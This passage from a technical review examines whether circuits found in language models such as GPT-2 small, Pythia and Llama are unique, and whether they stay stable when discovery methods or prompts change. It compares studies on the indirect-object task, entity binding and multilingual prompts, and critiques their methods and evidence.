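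Chen and colleagues also found pairs of circuits with low overlap for a set of grammar tasks and for completing Python documentation, and every circuit in these pairs scored at least 91.3%. The table below compares the reported pairs with two other measurements from the same experiments. The middle column is calculated from the edge counts of the first two circuits in a series of 20 searches with the penalty. The last column comes from pairs found without the penalty that differ only in their random seed.

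| Task (GPT-2 small) | Reported pair | First two of 20 searches with penalty | Two seeds, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object (IOI) | 4.1% | 12.9% | 18.5% |
| BLiMP grammar tests | 5.1% | 18.4% | 26.4% |
| "herself" or "himself" | 6.2% | 13.8% | 21.0% |
| "herself" or "themselves" | 5.3% | 14.7% | 21.1% |
| "these eyes" or "these eye" | 5.8% | 15.8% | 22.8% |
| Same, irregular nouns | 6.2% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
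| Same, with an adjective | 7.5% | 16.7% | 23.5% |
| Same, irregular and adjective | 6.4% | 16.9% | 25.9% |
| Python documentation | 11.0% | 12.8% | 21.3% |

The reported IOI pair is the least similar one that the search with the penalty found, so 4.1% shows how different two working circuits can be rather than how different they typically are. Circuits from different seeds share about a fifth of their edges, which is well above chance but far below what we would expect if each task had a single circuit.

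### Twenty circuits for one task

Chen and colleagues then repeated the search 20 times for each task. With the penalty, the IOI circuits averaged 928.5 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits, while 7,382 appeared in at least one. When only the seed varied, 20 edges appeared in every circuit and 6,560 in at least one.

The 11 common edges make up 0.15% of the union. Appearing in all 20 circuits is a much stricter requirement than appearing in two, so this figure isn't comparable to an overlap between two circuits. Even if a task had a core and each search had a 90% chance of finding each edge in it, only about 12% of the core would appear in all 20 circuits.

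The size of the union suggests that the circuits have more in common than this. Twenty random sets of the same average size would cover about 14,300 edges, nearly twice as many as these circuits do. By the last search, 83% of the edges in the new circuit had appeared in an earlier one, even though the search penalised reuse. The searches therefore seem to find different combinations of edges from a limited useful pool.

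The pattern was similar in Pythia-160M, the only other language model in the study. All 20 of its IOI circuits shared 39 edges, while 11,470 edges appeared in at least one of them. But the Pythia circuits did the tasks less accurately than those in GPT-2 small, with average accuracies between about 80% and 93%, and most were denser. They are therefore weaker evidence that several circuits can each perform the whole task.

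### Do other discovery methods disagree with themselves too?

A search with a penalty on overlap will naturally find circuits that overlap little, so Chen and colleagues also examined three methods without such a penalty, again on GPT-2 small.

ACDC visits the attention heads within each layer in order of their index, but this order is arbitrary because the heads run in parallel. When Chen and colleagues shuffled it and kept the threshold fixed, ACDC returned different circuits for IOI. When removed edges carried resampled values, 174 edges appeared in every run, about half of the average circuit's 353. With zeros instead, 302 edges appeared in every run, about a seventh of the average circuit's 2,195. The amount of disagreement therefore depends heavily on the kind of ablation. ACDC's circuits were 90.75% accurate with resampling and 87.5% accurate with zeros, both lower than DiscoGP's.

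EAP has no randomness of its own, so the researchers changed the names in the IOI prompts instead. As they let EAP keep more edges, the average overlap between the resulting circuits fell. Larger circuits overlap more by chance, so their size can't explain the fall. The highest-scoring edges may be fairly stable while the lower-scoring ones depend on the particular names, in which case larger circuits would include more of the edges that vary. EAP's circuits also did relatively poorly on the task, so their differences are limited evidence about circuits that work.

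Edge Pruning gives the most informative result because the researchers varied what the circuit had to reproduce. The circuit only had to get the task right in one version, but had to match the full model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary in the other.

| Task | What the circuit must match | Lowest overlap between two circuits | Average edges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Correct answer | 0.064 | 319.8 | 98.65% |
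| IOI | Whole output distribution | 0.340 | 498.5 | 96.95% |
| Python documentation | Correct answer | 0.109 | 1,749.0 | 99.75% |
| Python documentation | Whole output distribution | 0.344 | 3,427.5 | 88.25% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that matching the whole distribution makes circuits appear stable because the search keeps edges that the task itself does not need. That may be true, but some of the disagreement between circuits may also come from using too weak a requirement. Many subgraphs of a model with tens of thousands of edges can choose correctly between two names. Matching every probability rules out more of them and requires the circuit to behave much more like the model it is supposed to explain. But even the stricter requirement doesn't lead to one circuit, since the least similar pair still shares only about a third of its edges.

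### A circuit with three edges

Two circuits could differ in most of their edges and still share a small core that does the essential work. Chen and colleagues tested this by taking the edges that many IOI circuits had in common and keeping those that lay on a path from input to output. Even when this left only 11 edges, the resulting circuit scored above 90% on its own. They then searched the 11 edges exhaustively for the smallest subset that still worked, and found one with three edges:

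1. from the input to the first MLP block (MLP 0, counting from zero),
2. from MLP 0 to the value input of head 7 in layer 10,
3. from that head to the output.

This circuit scores 86.7% with everything else set to zero. The head it uses is unexpected, because Wang and colleagues classed it as a Negative Name Mover Head, which lowers the scores of the names it attends to.

Nothing from the prompt reaches the head's query or key, so the head must spread its attention evenly over the text. If the prompt contains "John" twice and "Mary" once, the head should lower the score of "John" about twice as much as that of "Mary", leaving "Mary" ahead. This explanation is inferred from the circuit's three edges, and no experiment has confirmed it. If it's right, the circuit does the task by roughly counting the names, without the Induction Heads, S-Inhibition Heads or Name Mover Heads that Wang and colleagues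 identified.

Chen and colleagues next tested whether any of these three edges was indispensable by removing them from the otherwise intact GPT-2 small. Removing any one edge left accuracy between 99.8% and 99.9%, so they conclude that no single edge is indispensable. Removing any two reduced accuracy to between 31.3% and 31.6%, and removing all three reduced it to 31.2%.

This is correct for the full model, but the three edges lie in series, and removing any one of them breaks the whole path. So the single removals show only that GPT-2 small can do the task without this path. In the isolated circuit, each edge is essential because without it nothing from the prompt can reach the output.

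The result for two edges is harder to explain. Once the edge from the head to the output is missing, the path is already broken. Cutting the edge from MLP 0 to the head as well can only change what the head sends to the MLP block in its own layer and to the last layer, yet accuracy drops from 99.8% to 31.6%. The loss must come from other paths that use these edges, perhaps because the model can compensate for one missing edge but not for two.

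The damaged model also does much worse than guessing, which is strange. A model that had lost all information about the names would be right about half the time, but this one ranks the wrong name higher on more than two-thirds of prompts, so it must still distinguish the names somehow. All the combinations of two or three edges also give nearly the same score, which suggests a common cause. The experiment doesn't identify that cause, so the drop is poor evidence that the three edges together form the model's core mechanism for IOI.

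### Is there a shared core after all?

The 11 shared edges are strong evidence against the claim that IOI has no core. The expected number of edges common to 20 random sets of this size is effectively zero. The search also kept these edges even though it penalised them. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues say that one could interpret the edges shared across runs as highly robust or essentially indispensable.

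When the researchers removed the three-edge core from the IOI circuits they had found with the penalty, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. When they prohibited these edges from the start, DiscoGP found no circuit that scored above 80%. The two circuits that overlap by 4.1% both score 100%, so each very likely contains at least part of the core. The overlap measure counts all edges equally, so it can be low even when both circuits depend heavily on the few edges they share.

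Chen and colleagues reply that the core only seems indispensable because IOI combines two kinds of prompt. The answer is the first name in one kind ("Mary and John ... John gave a drink to") and the second name in the other ("John and Mary ... John gave a drink to"). When they ran a separate search for each name order and excluded the core, they again found accurate circuits with fewer than 3.5% of the edges.

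But splitting the prompts by name order also makes the task easier. If the answer is always the first name, a circuit can score 100% by copying the first name, without detecting which name occurs twice. A circuit for the other order can copy the second name. Neither shortcut works on the full task, because the correct position varies. The counting procedure suggested above would work for either order, which would explain why the circuits found for the mixed task need the core, while those for each half can do without it.

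So the reply shows that circuits can avoid the core on two simpler tasks, but not whether any circuit can avoid it on IOI as a whole. Testing each of these circuits on the other name order would help settle this, because a circuit that merely copies the first name would choose the wrong name almost every time.

The core could also reflect the method. DiscoGP found all 20 circuits, using the same loss and setting everything outside each circuit to zero. A head that can do most of the task with only one value input is especially useful when everything else is set to zero. A search that used resampled values instead might not favour such a head.

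### Why there might be many circuits

Chen and colleagues offer a mathematical argument, which they call the Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis, for why a task should have several circuits. They treat a circuit's effect on the output as the sum of the effects of its edges. With enough edges, many different subsets will have nearly the same sum.

Suppose six edges contribute 1.9, 1.2, 0.4, 1.6, 1.0 and 0.9 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". The first three add up to 3.5, and so do the last three. Someone who looked only at the output could not tell these two circuits apart, although they share no edges.

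The general argument relies on the pigeonhole principle: if there are more objects than boxes, at least one box must contain more than one object. With 20 edges that each contribute between 0 and 1, there are 184,756 possible circuits of 10 edges, and each circuit's contributions sum to between 0 and 10. If we divide this range into 1,000 intervals of width 0.01, each interval contains about 185 circuits on average, so many pairs of circuits must have sums within 0.01 of each other.

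Small changes to the logits don't change the model's top answer if that answer leads by enough. Suppose the correct token's logit is at least $\gamma$ above every other token's. If a circuit changes each logit by less than $\gamma/2$, the correct token stays on top, because its lead over any other token shrinks by less than $\gamma$.

Two circuits with the same sum could still share most of their edges, so the proof needs another count to guarantee low overlap. In the example with 20 edges, any given circuit has 60,625 other circuits that overlap with it by more than a third. To guarantee a pair that overlaps by a third or less, one interval would have to contain more circuits than that. The average interval contains 185, so the counting argument can't guarantee such a pair, though one may well exist.

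The guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of prompts grows, because the two circuits have to match on every prompt. With two prompts, the same intervals give a million possible combinations, which is more than the number of circuits, so a matching pair is no longer certain. The formal model in the proof has one term for each head and MLP block, so GPT-2 small has 156 terms and about $10^{47}$ possible subsets. If each prompt contributes one score and we divide its range into only ten intervals, the guarantee stops holding before 50 prompts. The graph in the experiments has many more edges than the formal model has terms, so the guarantee would hold for more prompts there.

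The proof also depends on several assumptions:

- Edge contributions add up, and each stays the same whichever other edges are present. This is a local approximation around the full model, but the IOI circuits leave out about 97% of the edges.
- The model has no normalisation layers. GPT-2 does have them, and they rescale what each component reads according to everything else in the residual stream.
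- The full model's answer has a minimum margin on every prompt.
- Each circuit's logits stay close to the full model's. The pigeonhole step can't establish this, since it shows only that two circuits resemble each other, and both could be wrong.

The main theorem also assumes that two matching sets of edges with low overlap exist. A separate lemma derives such a pair from the counting condition. So the theory gives a plausible reason to expect many circuits in a large network, but it doesn't prove that GPT-2 small has several for IOI, and the evidence for that comes from the experiments.

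### Counting every circuit in a toy network

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so a search that finds several may still be misleading about how many there are. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One was an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

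They ran each subgraph as a standalone network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret these circuits as sequences of logic gates such as AND and OR. On average, each circuit had 535.8 interpretations consistent with its activations.

A circuit can have several interpretations because someone has to decide which activations count as 0 and which as 1. For example, Méloux and colleagues list a neuron in another network trained on XOR that behaves like a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1, if the boundary between 0 and 1 is set at −0.003. If the boundary is set at 0.321, the same neuron behaves like a NOR gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 0. Either interpretation can be part of a consistent account of how the network computes XOR.

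Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with a candidate algorithm and looking for it in the network. They used interchange interventions to check whether the network and the algorithm respond alike. They tried two algorithms by hand. Both passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the trained networks had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, presumably because the tasks had to share the same neurons. A language model is far larger than these networks but also has far more tasks to do, so it's hard to say from these trends alone whether it would have more interpretations or fewer.

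Méloux and colleagues tested one larger network, an MLP that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits.

The 85 circuits are not necessarily 85 separate ways of computing XOR, because an exhaustive count treats two circuits as different even if one is just the other plus a useless connection. Chen and colleagues measured how much their circuits overlap, but their results depend on a search. Méloux and colleagues avoided that dependence, but their networks have no attention heads or residual stream. Together, the two studies make it unlikely that non-unique circuits are merely an artifact of one algorithm. However, both teams tested each circuit by running it on its own.

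### Able to do the task, or used for it?

A subnetwork that can do a task in isolation may not be the one the intact model uses. This is the main objection to treating the circuits from *All Circuits Lead to Rome* as alternative mechanisms inside GPT-2 small.

Chen and colleagues partly anticipate this by saying that their circuits, unlike backup heads, are already present and active when the model runs normally. But every edge is active when the model runs normally, including edges that have no influence on the answer. To show that the model uses a circuit, they would have to show that the answer depends on what passes along the circuit's edges while the rest of the network is also running.

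The search itself gives a reason for doubt. It adjusts tens of thousands of switches until the remaining subgraph gets the answer right, which is a kind of training, even though the weights stay fixed. It also changes components' inputs. A head that normally reads the sum of a hundred other components might read only five of them in the circuit, so its output could be quite different than in the full model. The three-edge circuit is an extreme case. It does most of the task alone, but the full model does the task almost perfectly when any one of those three edges is missing.

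Removing a circuit from the model also leaves the question open. When one of the two IOI circuits (A) is removed, the model does no better than guessing, although 1,193 of the 1,289 edges in the other circuit (B) are still in place. Perhaps B can't work without the 96 edges it shares with A, in which case the two circuits are less independent than their low overlap suggests. Or perhaps the rest of the network interferes with B, in which case B works only when the rest is switched off and is weak evidence of how the intact model finds the answer.

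The opposite result would be ambiguous too. If removing a circuit had no effect, the model might still have been using it, because self-repair can make up for the loss. For example, the Name Mover Heads copy the name in an ordinary run, but the model can still name the right person after researchers remove them.

A similar dispute arose over interchange interventions. As Méloux and colleagues recount, Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that these interventions can activate "dormant pathways" that the model does not normally use, and so produce a misleading account of the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that an explanation found this way still lets researchers predict and control the model's behaviour. The two groups wanted different things from an explanation. Finding a pathway that can produce the behaviour may be enough to steer a model, but it isn't enough to show how the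 model arrived at a particular answer.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should also justify leaving parts out, based on the causal role of those parts. They argue that choosing the smallest circuit would not be enough, because an entirely different explanation might need just one more neuron. In their experiments, they could not identify a single explanation by its sparsity.

A more direct test of the two IOI circuits would keep all of GPT-2 small running and change only the values passing along the 1,062 edges that are in A but not B. A researcher could replace those values with ones from a prompt in which the two names have swapped roles. If the model's answer switched to the other name, the intact model would be relying on those edges. The same test on the 1,193 edges that are only in B would show whether the model relies on both circuits, one or neither.

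## Does rewording a prompt change the circuit when the answer stays the same?

Chen and colleagues mostly kept the prompts fixed and varied how they searched for circuits. Researchers test whether a model uses different circuits for different prompts by changing the prompts while keeping the model and the discovery method fixed. The changes range from a new pair of names to a translation of the whole prompt. Sorting them by size helps, because a different circuit is much less surprising after a translation than after a change of names.

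| Change to the prompt | Example | What changes for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped names | "Mary and John" becomes "Anna and Tom" | Which name is correct |
| Reworded instruction | "How grammatical is this sentence, from 1 to 5?" becomes "Rate this sentence's grammar from 1 to 5" | Nothing the answer depends on |
| Reordered template | "Mary and John went" becomes "John and Mary went" | Where the correct name stands |
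| Harder variant | An extra sentence mentions Mary again | How much the model has to rule out |
| Another language | "Quand Mary et John sont allés au restaurant ..." | Almost every token, and some of the grammar |

A result is direct evidence about circuit drift only if the task stays the same and the model still answers correctly after the change. Several of the best-known results meet only one of these conditions.

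### New names and new wordings

Small changes to a prompt seem to alter the circuit about as much as repeating the extraction does. Bayat Makou and colleagues found this when they replaced common words with rare ones in a copying task. Feldhus and colleagues found that rewording a judge model's instruction changed the circuit about as much as resampling the data. Chen and colleagues did get different EAP circuits by changing only the names in IOI prompts, but those circuits performed relatively poorly.

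All three studies average over many prompts, which could hide changes that affect only a few. In *Query Circuits* (2025), Wu and Barez look at one prompt at a time. They paraphrase it several times, extract a circuit from each version, and keep the most faithful one. For one randomly chosen IOI prompt, with circuits limited to 500 edges, 66 edges appeared in every circuit they compared, including one averaged over 1,000 prompts. Another 23 appeared in every circuit except the one from the original wording, so a circuit extracted from a single wording can miss edges that all the others share.

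Wu and Barez take the 66 edges as evidence of a shared sub-circuit. That seems reasonable, but the evidence comes from one prompt, and comparing edges can't show whether the model reached its answer in the same way for every paraphrase.

### Tracing one prompt in a single pass

Patching methods compare a prompt with a corrupted copy, so their results depend partly on the copy. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) avoid this by asking only why each attention head attended where it did. They call their method ACC++, where ACC stands for attention-causal communication.

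An attention head computes a score, $x_d^{\top}\Omega\, x_s$, for how strongly one position in the text, the destination $d$, should attend to another, the source $s$. Here $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the residual stream vectors at the two positions, and $\Omega$ is a matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. For each destination, the softmax function turns the scores for all possible sources into attention weights that add up to 1.

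Singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a matrix into simple parts, splits the score into a sum:

$$x_d^{\top}\Omega\, x_s = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_d^{\top}u_k)(v_k^{\top}x_s)$$

Each term works like a channel of strength $\sigma_k$. It contributes only if the destination vector has some part along the direction $u_k$ and the source vector has some part along $v_k$. Each head in GPT-2 small has 64 such channels. ACC++ uses them as follows:

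1. It takes a head and a pair of tokens, such as a head that attends from the final "to" back to "Mary".
2. It splits the destination vector into the outputs of earlier components, and splits each output along the head's channels. One component's output along one channel is a candidate signal.
3. It uses integrated gradients to estimate how much each candidate adds to the attention weight.
4. It removes candidates one by one, starting with the largest estimate, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges in the circuit.

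ACC++ does the same for the source vector, then repeats the procedure for each earlier head that sent a signal. The trace starts from the components that directly affect the correct answer's score and ends when no heads remain to be traced.

For IOI, the threshold is 2.5 divided by the number of tokens the head could attend to, or two and a half times an even share of attention. With 15 tokens, that is about 17%. Recalculating an attention weight takes only arithmetic on vectors from the original run, so the whole trace needs a single forward pass.

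The resulting circuits are small, averaging 85 nodes and 154 edges for IOI in GPT-2 small, compared with 205 and 639 for an earlier version of the method. Their edges record only influences on where a head attends, a narrower meaning than in most circuits. The trace also stops at MLP blocks, so it can show that a block sent a signal but not what caused the block to send it. To check whether the signals also affect the answer, Franco and colleagues intervened on them. Performance on IOI changed substantially, while intervening on random signals had much weaker effects.

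### Name order in GPT-2, wording in Pythia

Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 IOI prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. The correct name comes first in answer-first prompts ("Mary and John ... John gave a drink to") and second in answer-second prompts ("John and Mary ... John gave a drink to"). The wordings differ in details such as whether they use "After" or "While" and whether the two people went to a place, worked there or had an argument.

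The experiment traced only the prompts that the model answered correctly, and every prompt poses the same task, so it meets both conditions for measuring drift.

They compared circuits by measuring how much their edges overlapped, counting an edge as shared only if it also used the same channel. They then grouped the circuits by hierarchical clustering, which starts with each circuit in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose members are most similar on average.

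The three models gave different results:

- **GPT-2 small:** the circuits split cleanly into two groups, one for each name order, with no clear grouping by wording inside them.
- **Pythia-160M:** the circuits formed many small groups that followed the wording, with little sign of a split by name order.
- **Gemma-2 2B:** the circuits tended to separate by name order, but the boundary was blurred and several groups cut across both name order and wording.

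The grouping also works as a baseline. Prompts within a combination differ in names, places and objects. In GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the groups line up with the templates, which they would not do if those details changed the circuit as much as the template does.

The groups were clearest when Franco and colleagues included channels in the comparison, less distinct when they compared only edges, and least distinct when they compared only components. Prompt families therefore seem to differ more in what the components send one another than in which components take part.

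Two wordings of a prompt suggest how a small change can affect the circuit in Pythia-160M. In one, the two people "were working at" a place, and in the other they "were commuting to" it. The second wording contains "to" twice, once before the place and once before the missing name. In both circuits, head (4,5), meaning head 5 in layer 4, handles the repeated name. In the "commuting to" circuit, it also marks the second "to" as the one that introduces a noun phrase. The two circuits are otherwise very similar, so this extra step seems to be there to deal with the repeated "to".

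This explains a difference between two wordings, but not why Pythia's circuits don't split by name order the way GPT-2's do. The models differ in their training data and in how they represent position, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences.

### The same head with different inputs

For each name order, Franco and colleagues chose the GPT-2 small circuit that was closest on average to the others in its group as the representative. They then added up the signals coming into each head in the two circuits and compared the totals by cosine similarity.

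Some heads, such as (5,9), received almost identical signals in both circuits. In other cases, different heads received similar signals. For example, the inputs to head (3,2) at the destination in the answer-second circuit closely matched those to head (4,7) in the answer-first circuit. Comparing the circuits by component would show a difference here, even though the information may be the same.

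By contrast, head (9,9), a Name Mover Head, copies the answer in both circuits, but its destination signals in the two circuits have a negative cosine similarity, so they point in partly opposite directions. Its source signals have a similarity near zero.

To find out what the signals represent, Franco and colleagues collected passages of ordinary text in which each signal was strong and asked a language model to describe what the passages had in common. In one example, the answer is the second name: "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads wrote a signal at "Kelly" that the language model described as marking the second item in a parallel pair. The passages in which one such signal was strong include program code where "A2" follows "A1" or "Y" follows "X". Head (8,6), an S-Inhibition Head, wrote a matching signal at the final "to", and head (9,9) then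 attended from "to" to "Kelly".

The answer-first example was "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". "Justin" comes first, so the model can't get it by picking the second item. The signals in this example had vaguer descriptions, such as tokens in parallel structures that repeat or mirror something earlier.

Franco and colleagues conclude that the model uses different mechanisms to find the answer for the two name orders. But a single mechanism could also produce the negative similarity. For example, the position signal from the S-Inhibition Heads reverses when the names swap places. A single variable that takes opposite values for the two orders would produce inputs that point in opposite directions, even if the rest of the procedure were the same.

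The descriptions somewhat support the idea of two mechanisms, because a simple reversal should produce a "first item" signal in the answer-first prompt, and Franco and colleagues describe more general cues instead. However, a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote the descriptions, and another, Claude, helped pick out the most important paths. The comparison also uses only one prompt for each name order. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive, not conclusive.

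### Prompts that should defeat the circuit

An earlier study of GPT-2 small had suggested that its IOI circuit barely changes even on harder prompts. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tests the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. It adds a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary was happy", just before John gives the drink. Both names then appear twice, so a procedure that discards every repeated name has no name left to output. A harder version mentions "Mary" three times.

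| | Original prompts | "Mary" twice | "Mary" three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model's logit difference | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |
| Original circuit's logit difference | 3.119 | 2.722 | 3.174 |
| New circuit's logit difference | | 1.621 | 0.974 |
| Heads in the circuit for these prompts | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Edges in the circuit for these prompts | 110 | 120 | 130 |

Unexpectedly, the original circuit did better than the full model on both kinds of harder prompt. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits. Mean ablation blocks every path outside the circuit, and the circuit's only path from the text to the heads that detect repetition starts at the second "John", so those heads never receive the information that "Mary" is also repeated. In the full model they do, and head (8,6) divides its attention roughly equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary".

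So the original circuit's accuracy transferred well, but for a reason that doesn't apply to the intact model. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed this.

Nainani and colleagues then built new circuits by starting with the original one and adding paths from the repeated mentions of "Mary", with 10 edges for each extra mention. They also tested the other heads in the model and found none that mattered enough to add. The new circuits therefore contain every head and edge of the original, with an edge overlap of 92% for the first variant and 85% for the second. Adding to the old circuit makes a high overlap more likely, although the fresh search for important heads gave a similar result.

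The output did not stay fully stable in this experiment. Nainani and colleagues say that GPT-2 small predicts the right name over the wrong one about 89% of the time when "Mary" appears twice. That figure matches the probability implied by the average logit difference if only the two names compete:

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-2.118}} \approx 0.89$$

It therefore probably measures the model's typical confidence rather than the number of correct answers. When Wang and colleagues counted, they found that the model preferred the wrong name on 23% of similar prompts.

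After the prompt changed, the set of heads held up better than the explanation of what they do. Both names are repeated, so the model must use something else to choose between them, and name order seems to be part of it. The full model's logit difference was 2.829 when "Mary" came first and 1.199 when "John" did. Head (2,2), which attends to the previous token, gave about twice as much attention to whichever name appeared first.

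This fits the later finding that name order separates GPT-2 small's circuits into two groups. It also suggests why Nainani and colleagues found complete reuse while Franco and colleagues found two families. Nainani and colleagues pooled both name orders and compared heads and edges, whereas Franco and colleagues used ACC++ to trace each prompt separately and also compared the signals.

### How often does a circuit work on another variant?

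Rai, Geva and Yao ran a broader comparison in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (May 2026), using GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks. The variants differ in complexity (e.g. three people instead of two), syntax (e.g. word order or the position of the item in question) or vocabulary (e.g. "Person X" instead of a name).

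For each variant, they used EAP-IG to extract a circuit from 600 prompts, then tested it on 200 prompts from another variant of the same task. They counted a failure when the circuit was less faithful on those prompts than the other variant's own circuit, by more than sampling noise could explain.

| Task | Pairs of variants | Both directions work | One direction works | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
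| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Circuits worked in both directions for only 32% of the pairs. But about three-quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, in which the prompt lists objects and their boxes and then asks what one box contains. GPT-2 small can't do entity binding reliably, so the overall rate mostly describes one task in two models. There were no failures on the task of repeating a sequence.

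When one circuit works on another's prompts but not the reverse, it may be because the first circuit is larger, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found for their copying task. Size can't explain the difference here, because every circuit in the comparison contains 5% of the model's edges. Rai, Geva and Yao suggest that one mechanism may include the other, or that two different mechanisms may partly overlap.

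Edge overlap poorly predicted which circuits would transfer. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither. Two random circuits of this size would overlap by about 0.03, so even circuits that failed on each other's prompts shared far more edges than chance would produce.

The clearest trend comes from entity binding in Qwen2.5-7B. Each prompt lists eight objects and their boxes, starting with "The fan is in box E, the computer is in box H", and asks about one box. The variants differ only in where that box appears in the list. Circuits for neighbouring positions overlapped by 0.60–0.76, and overlap fell steadily with distance, to 0.41 for the first and last positions. Each circuit's faithfulness on another variant's prompts also declined with distance.

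Faithfulness dropped sharply when the circuit for the first position was tested on questions about the eighth, but the circuit for the eighth position still worked on questions about the first. This asymmetry and the gradual decline in overlap suggest that the circuit shifts with position, and make an abrupt switch between two unrelated mechanisms less likely.

### Did these variants preserve the answer and the task?

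The correct answer is a different object in each position variant, so the variants don't test whether the circuit stays the same when the answer does. But they use the same rule and the same kind of list, and Qwen2.5-7B answered 96–99% of questions correctly at the three positions for which Rai, Geva and Yao report accuracy.

In other cases, accuracy changed a lot. GPT-2 small answered about 99% of ordinary IOI prompts correctly, but only 60.8% of prompts with three people and 68.4% of prompts with an extra sentence about "Mary". These last prompts have the same structure as Nainani and colleagues' variant that mentions "Mary" twice. If a model is often wrong on one variant, a difference between circuits may partly reflect its mistakes.

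Llama-3.1-8B gives better evidence because it scored 100% on every IOI variant, so a drop in accuracy can't explain why a circuit fails on another variant. In two of its seven pairs of IOI variants, each variant's circuit failed on the other.

However, one of the IOI variants changes the task. It replaces "John gave a drink to" with a passive construction that ends "John was given drink by". The expected answer is "Mary" both times, but Mary receives the drink in the original and gives it in the new version. Rai, Geva and Yao describe the roles as preserved, but their own example contradicts this. A different circuit for the passive prompts could therefore be appropriate, because the task is different.

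### Grouping prompts by their circuits

Researchers usually extract one circuit from a whole dataset, so they could miss these differences. Rai, Geva and Yao tested this by combining two tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding. A circuit for entity binding scored 0.60 on entity binding and 0.12 on addition.

They then extracted one circuit from an equal mixture of both tasks. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, so one could not tell from these scores that it combined two jobs. About its edges, 28% appeared in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither.

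Within a single task, too, a circuit extracted from prompts in both IOI name orders might be faithful on all of them even if some of its parts matter mainly for one order.

Their proposed solution, Data-driven Circuit Discovery, sorts the prompts before extracting any circuits. The version they tested scores every edge separately for each prompt and keeps the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score. It then compresses each prompt's pattern to 20 numbers, groups prompts with similar patterns, and runs an ordinary discovery method on each group.

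The method separated different tasks perfectly. It also largely separated the seven pairs of same-task variants whose circuits had failed in both directions, placing all of the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts in groups dominated by their own variant, compared with about 50% for random groups. But the circuits extracted from these groups clearly divided the prompts by variant in only four of the seven cases, and weakly in a fifth. Circuits from random groups produced some division in two cases.

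For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones. Rai, Geva and Yao also supplied the number of groups in the within-task tests, which someone with an unfamiliar dataset couldn't do. And because the method starts from edge scores, it could group prompts that merely share words or sentence structure. The researchers therefore treat each group as a hypothesis about a shared mechanism, to be tested by running its circuit.

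The finding that different templates activate different circuits does at least hold across two quite different methods. ACC++ examines individual attention decisions, while EAP-IG estimates effects on the final answer.

### The same question in another language

Translation changes almost every token but keeps the question the same. Franco and colleagues wrote 800 IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced them in mGPT, a multilingual model. Most of the heads and MLP blocks involved were the same in all four languages, which agrees with earlier work on English and Chinese.

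The signals were more specific to each language. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, which suggests that only some signals are common to all four languages. In Gemma-2 2B, most components were again common to the four languages, but the circuits grouped by language rather than by name order.

Some of these differences are hard to avoid. The English "to" and the French "à" enter the model as different vectors, so a signal that identifies the word will probably differ even if later heads use it in the same way. The Spanish prompts also contain an extra pronoun, "le", before the verb.

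Circuits for more closely related languages were more alike. Franco and colleagues compared the distances between circuits with a database's measures of the distances between languages. In mGPT, the correlation was 0.83 for syntax and 0.88 for family relationships, and in Gemma-2 2B it was 0.80 and 0.84. However, they compared only four languages, which make six pairs. Three of the four are Romance languages, so the difference between English and the other three could account for much of the correlation.

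Translation keeps the task the same, but it's less certain that the answers stayed the same. Franco and colleagues state that they traced only correctly answered prompts in the English experiment, but they don't state this for the four-language one.

Attribution graphs suggest more sharing of circuits between prompts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers an antonym question in several languages. According to a summary by the software developer Willison (2025), the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. The correct answer is a different word in each language, so the output can stay the same only in meaning.

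Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when they trained models on different mixtures of languages. The models used highly similar features across languages, and language-specific processing appeared in the later layers, where they have to produce a word in a particular language. Models trained without any English had the same structure.

These results can fit with those from ACC++. An attribution graph built with transcoders describes what MLP blocks compute, while ACC++ describes what attention heads respond to. ACC++ also weights all signals equally when measuring overlap. If only some signals depend on the language, the circuits could group by language even though much of the computation is shared.

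### A shared core across different texts

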